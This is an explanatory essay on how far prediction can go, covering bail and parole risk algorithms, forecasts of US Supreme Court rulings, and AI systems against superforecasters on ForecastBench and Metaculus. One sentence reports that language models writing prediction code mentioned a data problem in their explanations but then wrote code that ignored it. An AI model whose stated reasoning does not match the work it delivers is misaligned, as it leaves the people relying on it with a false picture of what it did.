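Critics can object that judges see things the records leave out, such as a defendant who turns up drunk or a mother who promises to bring her son to court. If judges used those facts well, the people they jailed would be riskier than released people with the same records, and the simulation would exaggerate the algorithm's advantage.

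Kleinberg and colleagues found some evidence that judges didn't use such facts well. They trained a second model to copy the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, and its choices turned out better than the judges' did. This suggests that whatever influenced the judges besides those recorded facts made their decisions worse on balance. Dawes likewise found that formulas imitating psychologists beat the psychologists.

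Judges also pursue aims other than getting people back to court, and how to balance them is a matter of values. A judge who releases a risky defendant so that he can keep his job hasn't necessarily predicted badly. But two of the most obvious alternative aims don't explain the gap, because the algorithm could reduce every category of crime the researchers examined, including violent crime, and also reduce racial disparities in jailing. The researchers couldn't test every other aim a judge might have.

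The economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of the same city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News. Because this is a minimum, some of the other 80% may make such mistakes too.

Some evidence favours judges over algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of the PSA, a risk tool used before trial. The PSA's recommendations led to more wrong classifications than judges' unaided decisions, and in particular flagged more people who would not have reoffended. The 2020 study of Florida and Kentucky had found models more accurate than the PSA, so judges who beat it may still be less accurate than is possible. But a court that buys a poor tool could end up with worse predictions than before.

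### What rearrest measures

All of these studies used indirect measures of crime. The Florida data, for example, record arrests, but some people commit crimes without being caught and others are arrested for crimes they didn't commit.

This alone can put a low ceiling on accuracy. Suppose that 80 of every 100 defendants commit some offence within two years, and the police catch 60% of those offenders at random. The police will then arrest 48 people, the same rate as in Broward County. Someone who knew for certain which 80 would offend should predict an arrest for all of them, and would be right about 48. Adding the 20 who did not offend makes 68 correct predictions out of 100, which is no better than the formula Lin and colleagues built. The 80% and 60% are invented, but the example shows that a plateau at 68% needn't mean that people's behaviour is random.

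Luck only partly determines who is arrested. Sharad Goel, who worked on the study with Lin, told Scientific American that arrests for minor crimes depend on where the police are, and that in America police concentrate on minority neighbourhoods. A model that learns where police patrol will predict arrests better without getting any better at predicting who breaks the law. Movva (2021) argues in *Fairness Deconstructed* that much of the research on making such algorithms fair overlooks problems with the crime data. A machine could therefore become superhuman at predicting arrests while remaining no better than people at predicting crime.

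Earlier decisions distort the record too. If a prisoner gets drug treatment and then stays out of trouble, the data show a man with a drug problem who didn't reoffend. A model trained on many such cases may rate people like him as low-risk and not in need of treatment.

### The parole forecasting contest

In 2021, the research arm of the US Justice Department held a contest to see how much better modern methods could do. The data covered more than 25,000 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015 (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022, *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*). Contestants used data on about 18,000 of them to develop their forecasts, then estimated the probability that each of the other 7,807 would be arrested in the first year. They then made new forecasts for the second and third years, leaving out anyone already arrested.

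The table gives Brier scores for men, who made up most of the group. The last column converts the winning score into R².

| Year on parole | Men arrested | Base rate only | Best simple demographic model | Winner | Winner's R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31% | 0.215 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.11 |
| Second | 25% | 0.188 | 0.186 | 0.154 | 0.18 |
| Third | 21% | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.146 | 0.11 |

White and colleagues conclude that more advanced algorithms have improved forecasting. Their comparison doesn't establish that, because the simple models used only age, race and sex, while the contestants also had each person's criminal record. In Broward County, a formula using only age and previous convictions predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, and a similar formula might have come close to winning in Georgia. The contest also had no human forecasters.

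In the first year, one prize-winning entry had a Brier score of 0.192, just behind the overall winner's 0.190. The leading teams had probably extracted most of the predictive information in those records, though they may all have lacked the same useful facts.

The second-year forecasts don't show clearly how much of the error comes from events after release. For that round, the organisers added information about how parole was going, such as how often people attended their programmes and how many delinquency reports they received, and the winner's R² rose to 0.18. But the parole figures were averages over the person's whole time under supervision, up to three years, so they included events from after the period contestants were predicting, which a real parole officer couldn't have known about. The R² also fell back to 0.11 in the third year, although contestants still had the same information.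 Losing a job or relapsing into drug use must change some people's chances, but it is unclear how much it would help to update a forecast after a year using only what was known by then.

### Has the plateau moved?

Newer models have improved on some of the tools that courts use, but they haven't made reoffending easy to predict. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a machine learning tool that prison authorities had used for over 15 years. They identified who had reoffended after thousands of releases, and trained new models that predicted better than the tool and were still simple enough to read. They also found many models with similar accuracy. Such models can disagree about an individual prisoner, so the choice between them can still cause harm, though in this case the disagreements weren't necessarily severe.

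The clearest improvement came from new information. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,631 residents of low-security facilities in the American Midwest, where people with histories of crime and addiction wrote each other short notes of praise or criticism as part of their therapy. Facts recorded before they arrived barely predicted who would be back in prison within three years, with an AUC only slightly above 0.5. The AUC rose to between 0.70 and 0.72 when the researchers added data from more than 200,000 notes, which a language model had turned into numbers.

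So most of the initial failure came from missing data, and the notes supplied some of it. But they only raised the predictions to about the level that COMPAS reaches elsewhere with ordinary records. Nobody yet knows whether combining such notes with a good criminal record would raise predictions above that level, or whether the two contain much the same information. The language model was BERT, from 2018, and a current model might get more out of the same notes.

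General knowledge about crime hasn't helped much by itself. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found in one test that a language model's predictions of reoffending added nothing to the facts already on file. None of the recorded facts in that dataset predicted much, not even a defendant's criminal history, so the model had little useful information. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) found that language models did better when they were also given COMPAS scores or people's predictions, and were sometimes more accurate than the people. The paper still concluded that the models were too inaccurate for practical use, but the ones it tested are now more than two years old.

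Language models can also build risk models instead of making the predictions themselves. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models to write prediction programs for child welfare, health care and employment. As with the prisoner's drug treatment, earlier help had changed the outcomes in the data. Without a hint, the six older models never accounted for this in the child welfare task, and the five newest did so in 23% of attempts. With full instructions, the programs were right at least 99% of the time. In many of the failed attempts, the newest models mentioned the problem in their explanations but wrote code that ignored it.

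## Predicting court rulings

A court's ruling is exactly the outcome a forecaster is trying to predict, whereas arrest records only roughly measure who commits crimes. Rulings are also a good test of headroom, because people and programs have predicted many of the same cases. But predicting a ruling differs from deciding a case well, because a perfect predictor would reproduce the court's mistakes.

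Researchers have mostly studied the US Supreme Court. Its nine justices choose which appeals to hear, and usually affirm or reverse the lower court's decision.

### A formula against legal experts

Two political scientists and two law professors held a contest to predict US Supreme Court rulings in the term that began in October 2002. *Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions* (Epstein, 2004) explains that the political scientists' formula treated rulings as depending largely on politics and the facts of the case. The formula used only six facts, such as the area of law, the type of party on each side, and whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative. *The supreme court forecasting project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues) compared the formula with 71 law professors and 12 appeal lawyers, who each predicted only cases in their own field. Both sides had to submit their predictions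 before oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question the lawyers.

In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) reports that the formula predicted 75% of the cases correctly and the experts 59%. Taking a vote among the experts on each case raised their score to 66%. However, the formula and the experts were about equally accurate on the votes of individual justices, at 67% to 68%. A forecaster can do well on votes but badly on cases. For example, if the Court reverses by five votes to four and the forecaster misjudges one justice in the majority, the forecaster gets eight of the nine votes right but names the wrong winner.

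The experts' 59% accuracy is worse than it looks, because the Court has historically ruled for the side that appealed at least 66% of the time (Feldman, 2026, *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*). This may be because the justices have more to gain by overturning a decision than by upholding it. An expert who ignored the law and answered "reverse" every time would probably have beaten most of the others. Legal experts working alone, before the hearing, were therefore well below the highest accuracy possible.

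The formula may not have captured much more than the Court's tendency to reverse. When Stiglitz applied a simplified version of it to the 2024 term, it got 72% of cases right, compared with 73% for always answering "reverse".

### Two centuries of cases

A single Supreme Court term has only 50 to 80 cases, so luck can have a large effect on prediction scores. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) tested a model on 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015, training it only on terms before the one it was predicting. The model correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of justices' votes.

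How good those figures are depends on how often the most common result occurs, which has changed over two centuries. Katz and colleagues found that their model beat simple baselines over the whole period, but in the 2024 term it had almost no advantage. Stiglitz's rerun got 75% of cases right, compared with 73% for always answering "reverse", and the two-point advantage disappeared when he removed facts that nobody could have known at the hearing. One such fact is the date of the decision, which can be a clue to the result because a divided court may take longer to rule.

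### Language models against the crowd

Since 2009 the law professor Josh Blackman has run FantasySCOTUS, a website where anyone can predict the justices' votes. Its crowd predicted 81% of cases correctly in the 2021 term and 75% in the 2022 term (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, the Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS OT 2022*), then 83% in 2023 and 76% in 2024 (Blackman, The Volokh Conspiracy, *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024*, 2025). The crowd has more information than the experts of 2002 did, because players can wait for the hearing and read the commentary on it. The winner for the 2024 term, a politics student from St Petersburg with no legal training, relied mainly on the justices' questions. He listened for friendly ones, because justices press both sides but rarely help the side they will vote against.

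Stiglitz trained Llama 3.1, an open language model, on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms, using information from each case's lower court decision, written arguments and hearing transcript. He then tested it on the 2024 term.

| Predictor, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Formula like the one from 2002 | 68% | 72% |
| Katz and colleagues' model, without later facts | 68% | 73% |
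| Stiglitz's model, without the hearing | 70% | 71% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |

Stiglitz concludes that his model outperformed human crowds at predicting cases in that term, but the margin is tiny. For the 54 cases he sorts by how the justices split, his figures work out to 44 correct predictions for the model and 42 for the crowd. The crowd averaged about 79% over four terms, and a predictor with that accuracy would match or beat the model's 46 out of 56 in about one term in three. The crowd was clearly better at predicting individual votes, though it also had more information and more time.

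The model's gain over "always reverse" came from very few cases. It predicted an affirmance in only nine cases and was right in seven of them. It missed the Court's other eight affirmances, including five of the six unanimous ones.

That gain came entirely from the transcript of the hearing. Without it, the model did slightly worse than always answering "reverse". So part of what had looked like noise to the forecasters of 2002 was missing data, which the justices supplied at the hearing a few months before ruling. Early in his time on the Court, Chief Justice John Roberts noticed that the justices' questions hint at how they will rule. In a sample of 28 cases, he found that the side facing more questions lost 86% of the time.

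### Cases that nobody had decided

Forecasts made before a ruling are the cleanest test, since no model can have had access to the answer. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but much of their accuracy on individual justices came from distinguishing liberals from conservatives. They predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

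People who follow the Court disagree about how well AI models predict its rulings. Blackman, who helped build the model that Katz and colleagues tested, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that an AI agent will now be far more accurate than his old algorithm. In Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, Sarah Isgur of SCOTUSblog calls language models "notoriously bad" at the task, after trying one herself.

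Individual cases can support either opinion. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court considered warrants that let police collect the location records of every phone near a crime. After the hearing, the justices seemed inclined to allow them, according to the Associated Press. National Law Review gave the case materials to three legal AI products before the ruling, and all three predicted that the Court would reverse the decision against Chatrie. The Court ruled 6–3 that the police had carried out a search, which one commentator found somewhat surprising. The programs predicted the direction of the ruling better than the Associated Press did, but none predicted a 6–3 vote, and a rule of always predicting reversal would have given the same answer.

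*The Economist*'s forecasting program, SCOTUSbot, predicted that President Trump would lose his case on birthright citizenship, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings...*. He did lose, but the outcome was easy to predict. A newspaper analysis before the hearing had already described his chances as extremely low.

Prediction markets have started to cover the Court too. Traders bet more than $10 million on whether it would uphold Trump's worldwide tariffs. Before the hearing in November 2025, prices implied about a 40% chance that the government would win. That chance fell sharply while the government's lawyer was still speaking and settled at around 25%. The government lost in February 2026. One case can't show how accurate such markets are, but the written arguments had hardly moved the price, which fits Stiglitz's finding about how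 much the hearing reveals.

### Why some published accuracies mislead

Tests on old cases can leak the answer to the model, most simply when the rulings are in its training data. Stiglitz cites a test in which several language models got between 76% and 82% of the 2023 term's cases right, slightly less than the crowd. The Court had finished that term by July 2024, so any model trained later might have had those rulings in its training data, and its score wouldn't show whether it had predicted them or recalled them.

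Stiglitz mostly avoids this problem by using Llama 3.1, which Meta released before the 2024 term began. But he also used newer commercial language models to extract information from the documents. If their training data covered the rulings, their summaries might have been biased towards the Court's eventual decisions. His live forecasts for later cases don't have this weakness.

Many researchers randomly divide their cases into training and test sets, which can also leak information. A model may learn how the Court tended to rule in a given term from half of that term's cases and apply it to the other half, which no forecaster could have done when the term began.

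The best-known example of leakage is a 2016 study by Nikolaos Aletras and three colleagues. It covered 584 judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, half of which had found a violation. Their program read parts of each judgment, but not the verdict, and predicted it correctly 79% of the time. Newspapers reported that a computer could predict the court's decisions.

The court writes its judgments after it has decided the case. Judges have a reason to describe a prisoner's bruises in detail if they have concluded that guards beat him, and to dwell on the gaps in his story if they have concluded otherwise. A program can detect this difference and still be unable to predict rulings from the papers that the prisoner's lawyer filed. Aletras and his colleagues argued that the published facts were similar enough to stand in for those papers, but they didn't test this in their experiment.

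Masha Medvedeva and two colleagues examined the problem in a 2020 study of the same court. Their program was right in 75% of cases on average when they trained and tested it on a mix of old and new judgments. When they trained it on earlier years and tested it on later ones, accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. Medvedeva and colleagues have since argued that researchers should use the word "forecasting" only when a program works from documents that existed before the decision. They found that most work described as prediction only classifies decisions that courts have already made.

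In the same study, a program given only the judges' surnames predicted the ruling correctly 65% of the time. The surnames were therefore a useful predictor, though part of this accuracy may reflect which judges sit on which kinds of case.

### Two asylum judges in one building

The effect is much stronger in American asylum courts, where a single judge decides whether an applicant can stay. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared how often different judges granted asylum to applicants from the same country. One judge in Miami granted it to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%.

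Suppose a Colombian applicant is equally likely to get either judge, and the two judges hear similar cases. Before the court assigns a judge, the applicant's chance of a grant is 46.5%, so the best prediction is a refusal, which is right 53.5% of the time. Once the court names the judge, the best prediction is a refusal if it is the first judge, which is right 95% of the time, and a grant if it is the second, which is right 88% of the time. Overall accuracy rises to 91.5%, and the R² of the best probability forecast rises from 0 to 0.69, without any new information about the applicant.

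Nobody can know which judge will hear a case until the court assigns it, so until then the choice of judge is noise. Afterwards, the judge's name is in the court's files, and a forecaster who hasn't looked it up is missing data. A researcher whose records lacked the judges' names might wrongly conclude that asylum decisions are inherently random.

Those two judges are extremes, so the gain across a whole court is smaller. In a 2017 study, Matt Dunn and three colleagues correctly predicted 80% of asylum outcomes on the day a case opened, using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. Judges refused most applications, so some of that accuracy comes from the base rate.

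Greater accuracy here isn't a sign of better justice. A program that predicts the first judge will refuse is using information about the judge, not about whether the applicant would be in danger at home. Stiglitz treats predictability as a virtue because people can only follow the law if they know how courts will apply it. That reasoning only covers predictions based on the law and the facts. A prediction based on who the judge is can't guide anyone's conduct, and it would be less accurate if the court were fairer.

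### Courts mostly hear the close cases

Courts never rule on most disputes, and the ones they do rule on are unusually hard to predict. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in 1984. Suppose a woman sues a builder for $100,000 and a trial would cost each of them $15,000. If both think she has a 95% chance of winning, she will accept anything over $80,000 and he will pay anything up to $110,000, so they can settle. A settlement is impossible only if she rates her chances more than 30 percentage points higher than he does. Such a gap is unlikely when the evidence all points one way, but quite possible in a close case.

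Settlement lowers the highest possible accuracy in predicting rulings, even if the law stays the same. Imagine 1,000 disputes. In 800 of them, the law is clear enough for the best predictor to be right 95% of the time. The other 200 are close, and it is right about 60% of the time, which makes its overall accuracy 88%. If nine tenths of the clear disputes settle but only half of the close ones do, the court hears 80 clear cases and 100 close ones, and the best predictor's accuracy falls to 76%. A lawyer advising clients might therefore predict the law very well even though a study of court rulings made the law look erratic.

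The Supreme Court's cases have passed through several such filters. The parties didn't settle, the loser thought an appeal was worth the money, and the justices picked the case out of thousands, often because lower courts had disagreed about the law. The justices also prefer to hear cases they want to reverse, which makes the results a little easier to predict.

Stiglitz used his model to test Priest and Klein's theory. Its estimates of the chance of reversal averaged about 65%, and few were near 0 or 100%. He takes this as support for the theory, but a forecaster who knew nothing about individual cases would also give them all similar, middling probabilities, however clear they were. The model's estimates do seem to have been too cautious. If they had been exactly right, it should have predicted about 68% of cases correctly, but it predicted 82% correctly. Every prediction it made with at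 least 75% confidence was correct. Some cases were probably clearer than its estimates implied.

Not everyone with a weak case settles. A prisoner facing decades in jail may appeal on any argument that has a chance. This may help explain why Stiglitz's model got only six of the ten criminal procedure cases right, though ten cases is too few to be sure.

### How much room is left

No one has measured the highest possible accuracy in predicting Supreme Court rulings. Researchers can't compare rulings on identical cases, because each case is different, and the justices don't decide the same case twice. Past predictions give only a rough lower bound. The crowd has reached 83% in a good term, and Blackman puts the best players at up to 85%, although some of the best players' accuracy will be due to luck.

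Forecasting systems can clearly outdo individual experts who predict before the hearing, since a formula based on six facts beat them by 16 percentage points. The evidence that such systems can outdo a well-informed crowd is much weaker. The best language model in Stiglitz's comparison beat the crowd by two cases in one term but did worse at predicting individual votes. Both had trouble with the ten cases that the Court decided by seven votes to two, of which the model got six right and the crowd five. Those cases may have been close to random, but the shared difficulty could also come from both forecasters using the same public record.

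US Supreme Court justices vote in private within days of the hearing, then spend weeks or months writing their opinions. They sometimes change their minds, but for much of that time people inside the Court could predict most of the term's rulings. In May 2022 the news site Politico published a leaked draft of the decision overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had established a right to abortion, and the Court issued much the same opinion seven weeks later. So after the hearing, much of an outsider's error comes from not knowing the vote, which the Court deliberately keeps secret. A more intelligent machine wouldn't know the vote either, and could only try to infer it from the same questions and past decisions that people already study.

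## Forecasting world events: AI against the best human forecasters

People who forecast elections and wars, like those who forecast court rulings, work mostly from public records that AI can also read. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting world events. AI was then clearly worse than the best human forecasters, but by the end of 2026 the two were about equal.

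### Why both sides need the same unanswered questions

A forecaster's score depends heavily on the questions. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, contrasts asking whether Scotland will declare independence within weeks with asking whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. Anyone can say 1% to the first and expect a Brier score of about 0.01. A brilliant forecaster might average 0.2 on questions like the second, so we can't judge who is better by comparing the two scores.

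The questions also have to be about future events, because tests on past events can leak the outcome, just as they can with court rulings. An AI forecaster that searches the web may also find the outcome in an article that the search engine has misdated. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, casts doubt on several claims of superhuman forecasting for this reason. In one of them, a language model scored 0.093 on 177 past questions, against a human crowd's 0.095 (lower is better). The model won only after the researchers recalibrated its probabilities but not the crowd's, and the result didn't hold up on a different set of questions.

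### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, avoids this problem by using only questions about the future. Every two weeks, the institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions, split evenly between two types that count equally. Software generates the dataset questions from regularly updated data. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over the coming months. The market questions come from websites where people bet on or forecast events. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties.

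The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so the institute has to estimate each question's difficulty to compare the two groups.

For market questions, the institute subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the market scores 0.81. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.64, which becomes −0.17 after the adjustment, a good result on a question that surprised nearly everyone. For dataset questions, it relies on forecasters whose question sets overlap. If the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 on one set, and a new model beats the old one by 0.03 on another, the new model and the superforecasters are rated equal. This works only if the old model was equally good, relative to the others, on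 both sets.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). It projected parity for November 2026, give or take a year. The Forecasting Research Institute later reported that parity had probably arrived in July. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, luck alone would put it at least this far behind them 41% of the time (one-sided p = 0.41). For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure was about 15%, which is also too high to show a real difference.

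Cassi's system was the first named AI system to get ahead of the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of them in preliminary rankings. People are less likely to keep up on these questions because the work is mostly looking up figures and calculating how often things happen.

Harford gives more recent scores on the institute's index, which subtracts the square root of the Brier score from 1 and multiplies the result by 100. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. The superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. The gap between the superforecasters and the best AI systems is less than 0.001 in Brier score.

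### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied within days in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the institute compared constantly improving machines with people who had forecast only once, two years earlier, largely alone and with little chance to update. Teams of forecasters beat individuals in randomised trials. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters had also argued in a survey months earlier that if enough AI systems keep trying, one will eventually pass the human score by chance.

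The institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it announced a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The point about teams matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about them. The human score on ForecastBench is the median of many people's forecasts, so it has some of the advantage of a team, but the superforecasters couldn't argue with one another.

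Good Judgment's sharpest objection is that an AI system can score well on market questions by repeating a good market's price, without forecasting anything. For these questions, ForecastBench shows AI systems the market price from about ten days earlier. Bastani and colleagues had themselves found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

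In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested how much this matters by comparing 527 entries with the market price each had been shown. 442 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The institute's own basic models scored 51.5 on the index without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%. They scored 68.1 with the price, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it exactly.

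Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, at about 6 and 5 points above the score for copying the market price. So Cassi's system probably wasn't just copying. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. Dominus treats these two results as stronger than the rest because others had singled out both entries in advance. That is fair for the superforecasters but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it was already doing well on these questions.

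Half of the market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Nobody can improve much on a price that is that close to certainty and usually right, so these questions help make good forecasters' scores similar.

Good Judgment prefers a test by the *Financial Times* on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market stayed in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but that one result is weak evidence. Saying 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by less than 0.01 when the forecast is right and worsens it by about 0.15 when it is wrong. The Fed also makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, too few to show quickly which forecasters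 are better.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs a contest that meets most of these objections. Each season, ten professional forecasters with excellent records answer about 100 questions that AI systems (bots) also answer. The professionals have three days for each question and can discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots can't see. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through lucky answers to the shared ones. It then combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

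For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{probability the bots gave to what happened}}{\text{probability the professionals gave to it}}\right)$$

If the bots give 57% to something that happens and the professionals give it 60%, the bots score −5. If both give the same probability, the score is zero. The table combines results from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The last column shows what each average would mean if the professionals had given 50% to everything that happened.

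| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 44.7% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 49.9% |

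The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart about 94% of the time. The gap's interval in the table is derived from that p-value and is wide enough to include a sizable lead for either side.

In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. Using more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.

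An AI did win the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a larger contest open to everyone, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports. No AI had won a seasonal Cup before, and in July Metaculus forecasters had given an AI victory a 15% chance, according to Astral Codex Ten. The team contest is a better guide to who is more accurate, because the Cup has only about fifty questions and more than 1,000 people entered in spring, so its winner is usually both skilled and lucky.

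Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, though bots that trailed by 20 points a question in mid-2025 had closed nearly all of that gap by the following spring. The professionals might have lost without help from AI. Under the prediction's terms, the human team could use only simple automated tools, but *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that professionals now use language models too. In one experiment with 991 people, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

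### Level with each other, or at the ceiling?

Two forecasters with equal scores may both be making the best possible predictions, or they may be making mistakes that worsen their scores by the same amount. The Metaculus results give some evidence about which is the case.

For any given information, there is only one best probability. If two teams had the same information and had both reached the ceiling, they would agree on every question, and every score comparing them would be zero. In spring, the scores varied by about 18 points from one question to the next, which on a yes-or-no question is roughly the difference between forecasting 50% and 60%.

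If two teams are equally accurate but disagree, splitting the difference beats them both. Call their probabilities a and b, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2} - y\right)^2 = \frac{(a-y)^2 + (b-y)^2}{2} - \frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$$

The left side is the Brier score of the halfway forecast, which equals the teams' average score minus a quarter of the squared gap between their forecasts. If the teams are usually 10 percentage points apart, the halfway forecast beats them by 0.0025, so neither team can have reached the best score possible with their combined knowledge. That difference is tiny next to the professionals' usual score of about 0.12, but it is only the minimum possible room for improvement.

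The bots also make errors unrelated to noise. Metaculus found that recalibrating their 2025 forecasts, without adding any new facts, improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. One bot lost 80 points on a single question by confusing units. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) adds that bots still can't open some web pages that people can read, and takes this as a sign that they could still improve considerably. He works with Preseen, which builds such systems, but his examples are plausible. For one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, which few human forecasters would do.

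The best human and AI forecasters can also make the same mistake. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and in September it did. That alone proves little, since about one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. But a better forecaster could correct an error that goes in the same direction every year, and comparing humans with AI won't reveal an error they share.

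### What "3% better" means

The best-known evidence for a low ceiling on forecasting accuracy is *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which found that betting markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% for American football and 6% for films. Sharad Goel's summary of the same name on Messy Matters adds that the football market was only 1% better than a poll of fans.

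These percentages describe the typical size of an error, not how often a forecast is right. For football, a model that knew only which team was playing at home missed the final score by about 14.5 points. According to Astral Codex Ten, adding each team's win-loss record reduced that error by about 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4, half as much as the records did.

Converted into R², with the home-team model as the baseline, the win-loss model explains about 11% of the variation and the market about 16%. The same forecasts make the market look nearly 50% better than the win-loss model on this scale, but pointless on the original scale. Neither scale shows the most variation that any forecast could explain. The market would be close to a ceiling of 17%, but less than halfway to one of 40%.

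For films, the error is measured on a logarithmic scale because some films earn a thousand times as much as others. If a model is typically wrong by a factor of 3, a market with a 6% smaller error on this scale is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8. The model's inputs already included how many cinemas were showing the film and how many people had searched for it online, so traders had fairly little to add.

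Goel and colleagues anticipated the objection that football leagues keep their teams evenly matched, so they looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, which made up 37% of the total. The home-team model did worse in these games, with an error of 15.1 points, but the market still beat the win-loss model only narrowly, with an error of 13.0 points against 13.5. This shows that a simple model can nearly match the market even in lopsided games. The result doesn't carry over easily to politics, where a forecaster may have to judge whether a new government will last without any table of wins and losses.

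### How much room Alexander expects

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters and a 30% chance that it will level off just above them. To estimate how far it could go, he applies the size of each of several earlier advances to forecasting. The scale he uses gives −20 for always saying 50%, 0 for an average person, 35 for a professional and about 100 for perfect foresight. The last column shows the average probability each resulting AI would give to events that happen and that a market of top forecasters puts at 50%.

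| If AI's gain over the best people matched… | AI's score | Average probability given to the event |
|---|---|---|
| A market's gain over a simple model | 56 | 54% |
| The gain of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over other professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs' gain over human champions | 85 | 62% |

An average move from 50% to 54% can be useful. A well-calibrated machine could achieve it by forecasting 64% on half the questions and 36% on the other half, since 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 is about 0.54. Its Brier score on such questions would be 0.23 instead of 0.25, a gain of 0.02, which is as large as the superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5 in 2025. An insurer or a government choosing between two plans would often want to know whether a risk was 36% or 64%.

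Alexander admits that the figures rest on rough arithmetic, some of it done by AI. They also depend on another gain like the earlier ones being possible, which is the main question. The chess comparison is the least convincing. Chess has no noise, so the gap between a champion and a perfect player is entirely due to mistakes, whereas nobody knows how much of a forecaster's error comes from mistakes and how much from noise.

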